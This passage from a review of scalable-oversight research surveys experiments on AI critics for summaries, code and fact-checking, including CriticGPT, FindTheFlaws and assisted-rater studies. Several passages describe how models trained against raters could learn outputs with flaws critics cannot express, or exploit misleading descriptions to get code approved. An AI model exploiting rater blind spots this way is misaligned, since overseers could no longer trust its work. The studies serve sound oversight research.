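The methods can disagree when the model assigns a 90% chance of a flaw to the summary with the wrong notice period but writes a critique that mentions only problems with its style. Discrimination would discard that summary, but critique might keep it. If discrimination keeps better summaries on average, the model has information about their quality that its critiques do not convey to the human rater.

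For summarization, discrimination did better than critique, and the difference was about the same for small and large models. Giving the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved the critique method but did not seem to close the gap. The results were mixed on four artificial tasks with answers that a program could check. Discrimination also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and on a set of reading questions. Critique can do better because it lets the model make uncertain guesses and have someone else confirm the right ones.

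Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Raters could find no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'. The models' ability to critique therefore improved faster than the task became harder. But the gap between the flaws they could detect and the flaws they could explain did not shrink, which suggests that a larger critic will still leave raters unaware of some flaws it can detect.

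If developers train a model to produce summaries for which the rater sees no valid critique, the training does not penalise flaws the critic cannot express. Saunders and colleagues did not run this training, but they tested using critiques to select from larger sets of summaries. Choosing from four was better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was no better than four and possibly worse. The result is noisy, but strong selection against a critic would have this effect if it favoured summaries with such flaws.

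Saunders and colleagues also raised a less worrying explanation for part of the gap. The discriminator might mark a summary down because its style matches that of a contractor whose summaries tended to be poor, without having detected any flaw. If so, the critic was not leaving out anything useful, and better critique training could never close the gap completely.

### FindTheFlaws

To test critics on harder material, researchers need flawed answers whose errors experts have already located. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five sets of them, and the AAAI conference published the work in 2026:

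- *Modified TheoremQA* has 95 questions from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. GPT-4 inserted an error into each expert solution, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the results.
- *Adversarial MedQA* has 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Its mistakes are the model's own, and clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.
- *GPQA Diamond Plus* has 191 graduate-level science questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, edited flawed solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them.
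- *CELS* has 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. At least two experts checked every sentence.
- *Python650* has 648 programming problems. Half come with a subtly broken program, and all come with arguments for and against the program's correctness.

Recchia and colleagues tested five models released in late 2024 and early 2025. For each solution, or each sentence in CELS, a model had to decide whether it was flawed and describe the error. Another model then compared the description with the expert's. The table gives the results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was among the strongest:

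| Dataset | Flawed items marked as flawed | Error correctly described | Sound items marked as flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 99% | 75% | 23% |
| CELS surgery | 85% | 82% | 6% |
| CELS law | 48% | 46% | 8% |
| CELS Lojban | 90% | 72% | 33% |

On the science questions, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution but described the right error in only 62% of them. Part of this gap arises because the model tended to reject solutions in general. The last column shows that it also rejected 45% of the sound ones, so it must have rejected some flawed ones without finding the flaw. A rater who trusted its verdicts would have caught almost all the bad solutions but thrown out nearly half the good ones, and a rater who followed its explanations would often have looked for the error in the wrong place.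 In surgery and law, the gap is only two or three points, probably because the model judged one sentence at a time and had less text to search.

The strongest critic varied by subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described 82% of the errors in the legal arguments, compared with 46% for o3-mini. Looking only at verdicts can hide differences between models. GPT-4o was nearly as good as the leading models at separating sound from flawed science solutions, but it described the right error in only 41% of the flawed ones.

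The human baselines were often no better than the models. On the medical questions, a single clinician described the same error as the reference expert 34% of the time, about half as often as o3-mini. The human expert did much better than every model only on Lojban, describing 87% of the errors. Part of the shortfall on the other tasks comes from disagreement about what counts as the error. Even when the researchers gave a model the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it identified the same first error as the experts in only 74% of the science questions.

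Recchia and colleagues also tested whether models could find the fault in an argument that reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason. The best model did so 24% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. The researchers thought the task was partly ambiguous, but a critique with a correct verdict and faulty reasoning is particularly hard for a rater to assess, because checking the verdict doesn't reveal the fault.

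FindTheFlaws tests critics on their own, so it does not show how much they would help a person. Recchia and colleagues acknowledged that many of its errors are artificial. They did not train any model to produce errors that escape a critic.

### Newer tests of critics

Critics have improved since then, but the tests have also become harder. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models could judge 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 55%. Across all the models, the rejection rate was an average of 12 percentage points lower when only rejections with a sound reason counted.

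Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at proving the undergraduate problems, but it rejected only 38% of invalid proofs, the lowest rate of the eleven models, and accepted 96% of valid ones. Kong and colleagues had deliberately kept proofs on which repeated checks by another model disagreed, so these rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary proofs.

Scientific papers are harder still because they are long and the error can be anywhere. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs of papers and inserted errors, and the best model identified at most 39.1% of the errors even with ten guesses per paper. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used real errors that mathematicians later corrected in their own papers. After eight runs, both AI checkers still missed about 40% of the known errors and reported several other errors per paper that had not been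 annotated. Some of these may be real, but a referee would have to check each one.

Another concern is that the same network wrote and critiqued the summaries in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, compared how well models found errors in their own reasoning and in other models'. Only two models were better at finding their own errors, and some of the strongest critics overall were markedly worse at it. A model that is good at finding other models' errors may therefore be poor at reviewing its own work.

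### Critiques of critiques

When a rater cannot judge a critique, a second critic could review it. Saunders and colleagues suggested training such critics of critics. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the idea with 32 graduates (a different Wen led the RLHF experiment). Some participants answered exam questions, others compared two of those answers and gave their own verdict, and others compared two of these comparisons and also gave their own verdict.

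On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%, with each step taking about 15 minutes. Participants at the later steps could draw on the earlier work, so the fair comparison is with a vote that uses the same total effort. A majority vote of several first-level critiques reached 87%. Across the five subjects, the critique of critiques beat this kind of vote by zero to four points, a small gain on sets of 64 questions.

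Participants then judged work by AI models on questions that were too hard for most of them. On difficult mathematics, they answered 44% of questions correctly on their own, and the larger model answered 63%. Participants who compared two of the model's answers reached 69%, and those who also saw its critiques reached 70%. Adding the model's critiques of its own critiques lowered accuracy to 66%. People and model together did better than either alone, but nearly all of the improvement came from comparing two answers, and the critiques added less than two points.

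## Experiments with critics for code

Code is harder to check than a summary because a program can look tidy and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and because the rater may not know the library it uses. But people disagree less about whether a bug is real than about whether a summary is good, which makes code a convenient subject for experiments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI that caught more planted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

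### Planting bugs to train a critic

CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and writes several comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only if they are in the folder /safedir. Its function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that folders with similar names could get past this check. This was correct, because the path of a file in /safedir2 also begins with "/safedir".

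OpenAI's earlier critic for summaries learned by imitating people, but CriticGPT learned through RLHF, which required raters to decide which critiques were better. Raters who cannot judge the code may not be able to judge critiques of it either, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant the bugs themselves.

A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for them. They replaced the critic with a newer one twice while collecting data, so many of the later bugs were ones that an early version of CriticGPT tended to miss.

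The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a false alarm, which the researchers call a hallucinated bug. The contractor also rated each critique overall relative to the others. The researchers then trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

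Planting a bug in the code helps because the contractor knows it is there and can see which critiques found it. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse, although the researchers measured this using GPT-4 instead of the contractors.

The bugs people plant differ from the ones ChatGPT makes, so McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, taken from programs that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. These were less severe than the planted bugs and easier to catch, since a person had already caught each one. Neither test set contains the errors that matter most for training, which are those a model makes by itself and raters tend to accept.

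Training on planted bugs also affected which errors the critic reported. Compared with ordinary ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The examples researchers choose can therefore teach a critic to overlook some kinds of error, even when every rating in its training data is accurate.

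### Trading caught bugs against false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false alarm. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms would be best for training a chatbot, and collecting a separate set of ratings for every balance they wanted to compare was too expensive. They instead built a search procedure that lets developers set the balance after the critic has been trained.

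The procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic begin by quoting a piece of the code, so that it has to comment on something. The critic writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of those with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The procedure chooses the one with the highest value of

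reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose one critique makes two comments and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another makes five comments and scores 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The three extra comments lower the reward-model score by 0.2 each, so the long critique wins only when the modifier is above 0.2. A low modifier therefore keeps only comments that the reward model rates as sound, while a high one also keeps doubtful comments.

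The researchers used four settings, which gave CriticGPT averages of two, three, four and five highlighted passages per critique. Most of their results use the setting with four. The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT more thorough, but its critiques still contained too many spurious claims to match CriticGPT's at the more cautious settings.

### How much the contractors gained

For a human baseline, contractors reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they declined only 4% of the tasks. Other contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing where each came from.

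| Comparison | Kind of bug | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | Planted | over 80% |
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | Natural | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | Natural | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |

If contractors had no preference, these figures would be 50%. For the natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues give 69% confidence intervals, which extend two or three points either side. The more common 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still entirely above 50%.

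OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. That figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, which is weaker evidence than a count of bugs caught. The announcement also gives a figure of 63%, which compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT but is easy to misread as a comparison with people. The figure for CriticGPT against people is almost the same.

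McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as of a particular library, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to find. OpenAI's training greatly improved the critic. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the catch rate on planted bugs that CriticGPT reached through reinforcement learning alone.

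Assisted contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. On natural bugs, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and clearly more thorough than those of unaided contractors. They contained fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors. For a given level of false alarms, assisted contractors were more thorough than CriticGPT alone at any length setting. They complemented CriticGPT in a limited way, mostly by filtering its comments, so they probably missed most of the bugs it missed.

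These measurements also depend on the contractors who did the scoring. They had a description of one known bug, but had to judge for themselves whether a critique had missed something else or made something up, and they agreed less on those questions. If CriticGPT invented a plausible bug, the contractors could have counted it as real. The scorers came from the same pool as the people who wrote the critiques, so both groups would have been weak on code that used a library few of them knew.

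Saunders and colleagues had found that their summarization model could often tell that a summary was bad without being able to say why. In a side experiment on whether critics can explain everything they detect, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify programs as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics for code can therefore find flaws that a classifier misses, and McAleese and colleagues concluded that classifiers were a poor way to find out what a model knows.

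### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they fell outside CriticGPT's training. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

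These figures come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques make raters four times as likely to notice an error. The 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. Suppose an unaided second rater would mark down 6% of all answers, and CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all answers, including all of that 6%. Second raters would then have marked down 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques.

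Contractors in the first group had also read a critique alleging a problem before they judged the answer. It may have shown them a real error or persuaded them that a good answer was bad. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show some contractors the flagged answers without the critiques, and have experts check the problems confirmed by the contractors who saw them.

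If most of the difference came from selection, CriticGPT would still be useful for deciding which ratings to recheck. The researchers found that starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest led to more confirmed problems and fewer false alarms. But the comparison of 24% with 6% gives little idea of how much the critiques improved the contractors' judgement.

### Whether better reviews train a better model

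OpenAI wanted better critiques in order to train better chatbots, but the study did not test whether better critiques have that effect. McAleese and colleagues describe an ideal experiment that would train one model on ratings from assisted contractors and another on ratings from unassisted ones, then compare the code the two models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training. They note that this assumption might be wrong because critics can remove some human biases but add others, and "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance".

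Contractors who all start from the same critic's comments are likely to make the same mistakes, which do not average out. In the /safedir example, CriticGPT, which sometimes overstates how serious a problem is, also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else. If contractors regularly accepted such complaints, the reward model would learn to favor code that handles requests nobody made, and the chatbot would learn to write it.

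In one experiment, the researchers measured directly whether critiques helped contractors choose the right answer. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution helped slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. The critic was an early version without the search procedure.

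This negative result is in the appendix, but it deserves more weight because raters in RLHF also choose between two answers. Saunders and colleagues found no clear gain on this task either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed because they had sampled many solutions to find each pair and gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. But training a chatbot against a rater also involves many attempts and favours the ones the rater approves, so a critic that gets one attempt may face the same imbalance during training.

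The study also covered only short programs. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or a few dozen lines of Python. CriticGPT never had to look through a project with several files, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. OpenAI warned that if an answer is complex enough, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate it.

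### Developers who follow the critic's list

CriticGPT's results leave open how a critic affects the reviewer's own search for bugs. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, from logic bugs to misleading documentation. Each developer wrote some reviews alone and some starting from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, the developers started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatic.

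| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers given GPT-4's review reported more issues but found no more of the planted ones. Two experienced developers rated most of the extra issues as minor. GPT-4 had missed some serious bugs, including one in a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. The developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points, and they mostly commented on the lines it had already picked out.

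A rough calculation estimates how much less developers with GPT-4's reviews searched for other issues. The reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers kept 89% of those, they got about 37% of all the planted issues from GPT-4 and found only another 13% themselves. Since GPT-4 had missed 58%, they found about 22% of the issues it missed, whereas unaided developers found half of all issues. The drop is similar to the one in the earlier hypothetical example, where a rater's catch rate for unflagged flaws fell from 30% to 15%. The calculation mixes averages with medians, and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for anyone to find, so the real fall in attention could be smaller.

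The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Tufano and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost exactly unchanged, but the margin of error runs from about half the unaided odds to about double. Neither kind of review saved the developers time, since they still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggested showing the AI's review only after developers have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their search.

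### Critics on whole software projects

Critics can now handle much longer code than CriticGPT could. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to a project. It has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two projects at one large company. Each change contains a bug that people found and fixed later. Reviewers had caught about half of the bugs in the open-source changes before the changes went in.

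The bugs in the second half are the closest these studies come to errors that people naturally accept, although developers rather than chatbots wrote much of the code. The best critic, an agent running Claude Opus 5, included 64.2% of these bugs among its five most important comments, along with 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught, for an overall catch rate of 71.9%. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7% overall.

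Much of this improvement came from longer lists of comments. The newer agent made about six comments per change and the older one about two. If only the first comment counts, the catch rate rose much less, from 36% to 42%. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how much extra checking the longer lists would require. Of the bugs that agents found, 89% were among their first three comments.

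The odds of an agent catching a bug were about 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the change itself as when finding it required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaves when it runs. Agents also did worse on larger changes. On the company's code, catch rates fell by up to 25.5%, partly because only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Some agents accepted code authors' misleading descriptions of their changes. A model trained to get its code approved could learn to exploit this weakness.

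Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. They added the bugs that people caught to those the agent would have caught among the rest, but no one reviewed code with the agent's help. The figure assumes that reviewers would search just as carefully with the agent's comments in front of them and would accept every correct comment. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, however, developers searched less widely when they had GPT-4's list. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found, so it cannot reveal a blind spot that people and agents share.

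Human reviewers were better at noticing hard-to-maintain code, while agents were better at noticing severe bugs and reliability problems. The critic did much worse in an earlier study, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), which compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the reviewers but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to real quality problems. The study used an older model and covered every quality issue a reviewer had mentioned, not just bugs.

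A critic may also have to judge a coding agent's whole run of work, including many edits and test results. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model trained to predict whether such a run produced code that passes its tests. On one set of 5,846 runs, the model was right 62% of the time, but a baseline that gave every run the more common verdict would have been right 68% of the time. On a set of 11,872 runs, the model was right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the baseline. These figures measure only whether the verdicts were correct, and a rater would also need the reasons for them.

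### False alarms on working code

A critic that usually finds something wrong can do harm when the code is right. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirements. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when also asked to explain the fault and propose a fix. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Cihan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, also found that GPT-4o was right about whether AI-written code was correct only 68.5% of the time.

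If asking for explanations raises false alarms, a verdict without an explanation might be more accurate, but it would leave the rater with nothing to check. Jin and Chen propose also testing the suggested fix. Their filter runs the original program and the corrected version on the same tests, which can show that a reported fault is not real.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a critic whose output nobody filters in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a second model inspected each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version.

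| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The weaker model made the stronger model's work worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and repaired only three. The stronger reviewer helped a lot, but the result was still slightly below what Claude Opus 4.7 achieved when it wrote the solutions itself, so neither pairing showed complementarity. When the models reviewed their own work, GPT-5.5 repaired many of its errors, which means that a model can sometimes recognise mistakes it has just made, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing overall. A human rater could have rejected the bad corrections, but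 only by checking them, and the developers who worked with GPT-4's reviews kept most of what it gave them.

### Training critics on test results

CriticGPT's rewards came from contractors' ratings, so its training could favour critiques that merely convince contractors. With code, rewards can instead come from running tests. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to write feedback that helps another model correct its code. The critic was rewarded when the corrected code passed tests, without any human ratings. On difficult programming benchmarks, repeated rounds of critique and revision improved results by up to 106.1% in relative terms.

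*ExecuCritic* (2026) addresses the mismatch between planted and natural bugs by training the critic on programs the author model is currently writing, using hidden tests to determine which are correct. As the author model changes, the critic trains on its new mistakes. However, the author and the critic are small trained additions to one shared model, so a misconception in that model could affect both.

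A reward based on tests can also leave the critique itself unchecked. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards the model on critique tasks whenever its final verdict on a solution is correct, whatever reasons it gives. FindTheFlaws showed that models often reject a flawed answer without describing its actual error, and this kind of training does not directly correct that.

Tests also cover only what their authors thought of. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment with five short functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as insurance or aviation maintenance. Depending on the function, the AI reviewer caught the bug in anywhere from none to all of its runs. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. In all five runs, the reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the function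 correct. Five functions are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the repeated miss looks like a blind spot in the critic, and a rater with no background in finance would have had little reason to question the verdict.

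## Experiments with assisted fact-checking

A code critic both finds the relevant lines and judges that they contain a bug. In fact-checking, researchers can separate these two kinds of help by comparing evidence alone with a verdict and reasons. Most experiments since 2023 have found that a verdict with reasons helps raters when the AI is right and misleads them when it is wrong. Evidence alone usually helps less when the AI is right but rarely does harm.

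### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims as true or false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool people, and half of the claims were true. The researchers divided the raters into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had selected. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

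| What raters saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are averages of the columns beside them, weighted to reflect that ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. A rater who accepted every verdict would also have scored 78%, so none of the groups did better than the AI alone.

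On average, the explanations helped raters as much as the paragraphs did and took much less time, about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, raters who read its explanation did 14 points worse than raters without either aid, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

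In the table, raters were eight points more accurate with the explanations than with the paragraphs when the AI's verdict was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations are therefore the better aid only if the verdict is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy was above that threshold when it had the paragraphs to read, but only 59.5% without them. Training an AI against the assisted rater could also push its accuracy below the threshold.

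When raters reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason, at 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx, New York. Contradictions would probably be a less useful clue with a model that writes better, such as Wen and colleagues' reading model after RLHF.

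Showing raters ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the ones it had got right. Raters had to choose between the two arguments, and ChatGPT could often argue well for the wrong side. When asked to support a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it stated that he did, although he ranked fifth. In about 42% of the reasons raters gave, they had just compared how convincing the two sides were.

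Giving raters the paragraphs along with the explanation did not clearly help either. These raters took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for raters who had the paragraphs alone. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

The paragraphs the search program found contained everything needed to settle the claim in only 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and the raters' accuracy fell too. Raters who depend on an AI's search results can avoid its errors of judgement, but they still lack any evidence the search missed.

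### Whether raters read the evidence

Si and colleagues' experiment was small, and two larger ones have since tested parts of it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, together with the answer of an invented AI called Theta. The questions were ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got right. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The percentages show how often people's own final answers were right:

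| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The pattern matches Si and colleagues' result. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped in both cases. If right and wrong answers are equally common, people average 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. Adding an explanation to the sources lowers the average slightly, to 51.5%.

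However, people opened the links only 22–28% of the time, so reading the sources explains only part of the benefit. In their comments, 45 people said they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it, but 29 said they had done so because there were no sources. If an AI always attached links, the second group would lose that reason for suspicion. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many of the citations that Naboulsi examined.

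People again accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach and got a partly different result. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same page with one click. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's degree of certainty, and a third read no explanation. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

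With the documents close at hand, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants who read reasons for the verdict accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those who read about the AI's certainty and 35.5% for those who saw no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so explanations need not cause over-reliance when the evidence is easy to check.

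But the explanations made people read less. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% in the other two groups. Reading less did no measurable harm with two documents and five minutes, but it could matter more with longer documents or hurried raters. The experiment also had no group without documents, so it cannot show how much the documents helped. And participants could reject a doubtful verdict without working out whether the claim was true, but a rater producing training data would have to work that out.

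*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's fact checks did not make readers better at judging headlines. The model affected what readers believed even when it answered "unsure", so admitting doubt is not enough to make an assistant harmless.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough study of assisted fact-checking. Unlike the others, it used real chatbot output and let the AI decide most cases alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024)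 described the design as a sandwich, in which the raters are weaker fact-checkers than the AI and the AI is weaker than the experts who labelled the sentences. The experts' labels can therefore show whether raters and AI together get closer to expert level.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, and copies relevant quotations word for word. It then reasons about each claim and gives an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of the remaining runs that agree with that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs call the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence.

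Without the checker's help, 475 crowdworkers who could research the sentences online judged them correctly 75.1% of the time. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, but it was less accurate when it was less confident, and raters' accuracy fell less on those sentences. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On these, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' votes for these sentences corrected a net of about 30, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3% and so achieved complementarity.

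The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same 1,918 sentences and did not test it on new ones, so the measured gain may be somewhat too large. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on using exactly 62%. New ratings collected later gave a similar gain at 62%, although the sentences and the checker's verdicts were the same as before.

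Routing also misses errors that the checker makes confidently. The checker must have misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that it did not pass to raters, more than half of all its errors. Some of these may instead be mistakes in the experts' labels, but no rater would look at any of them. Even if the raters had judged all 280 of their sentences perfectly, total accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

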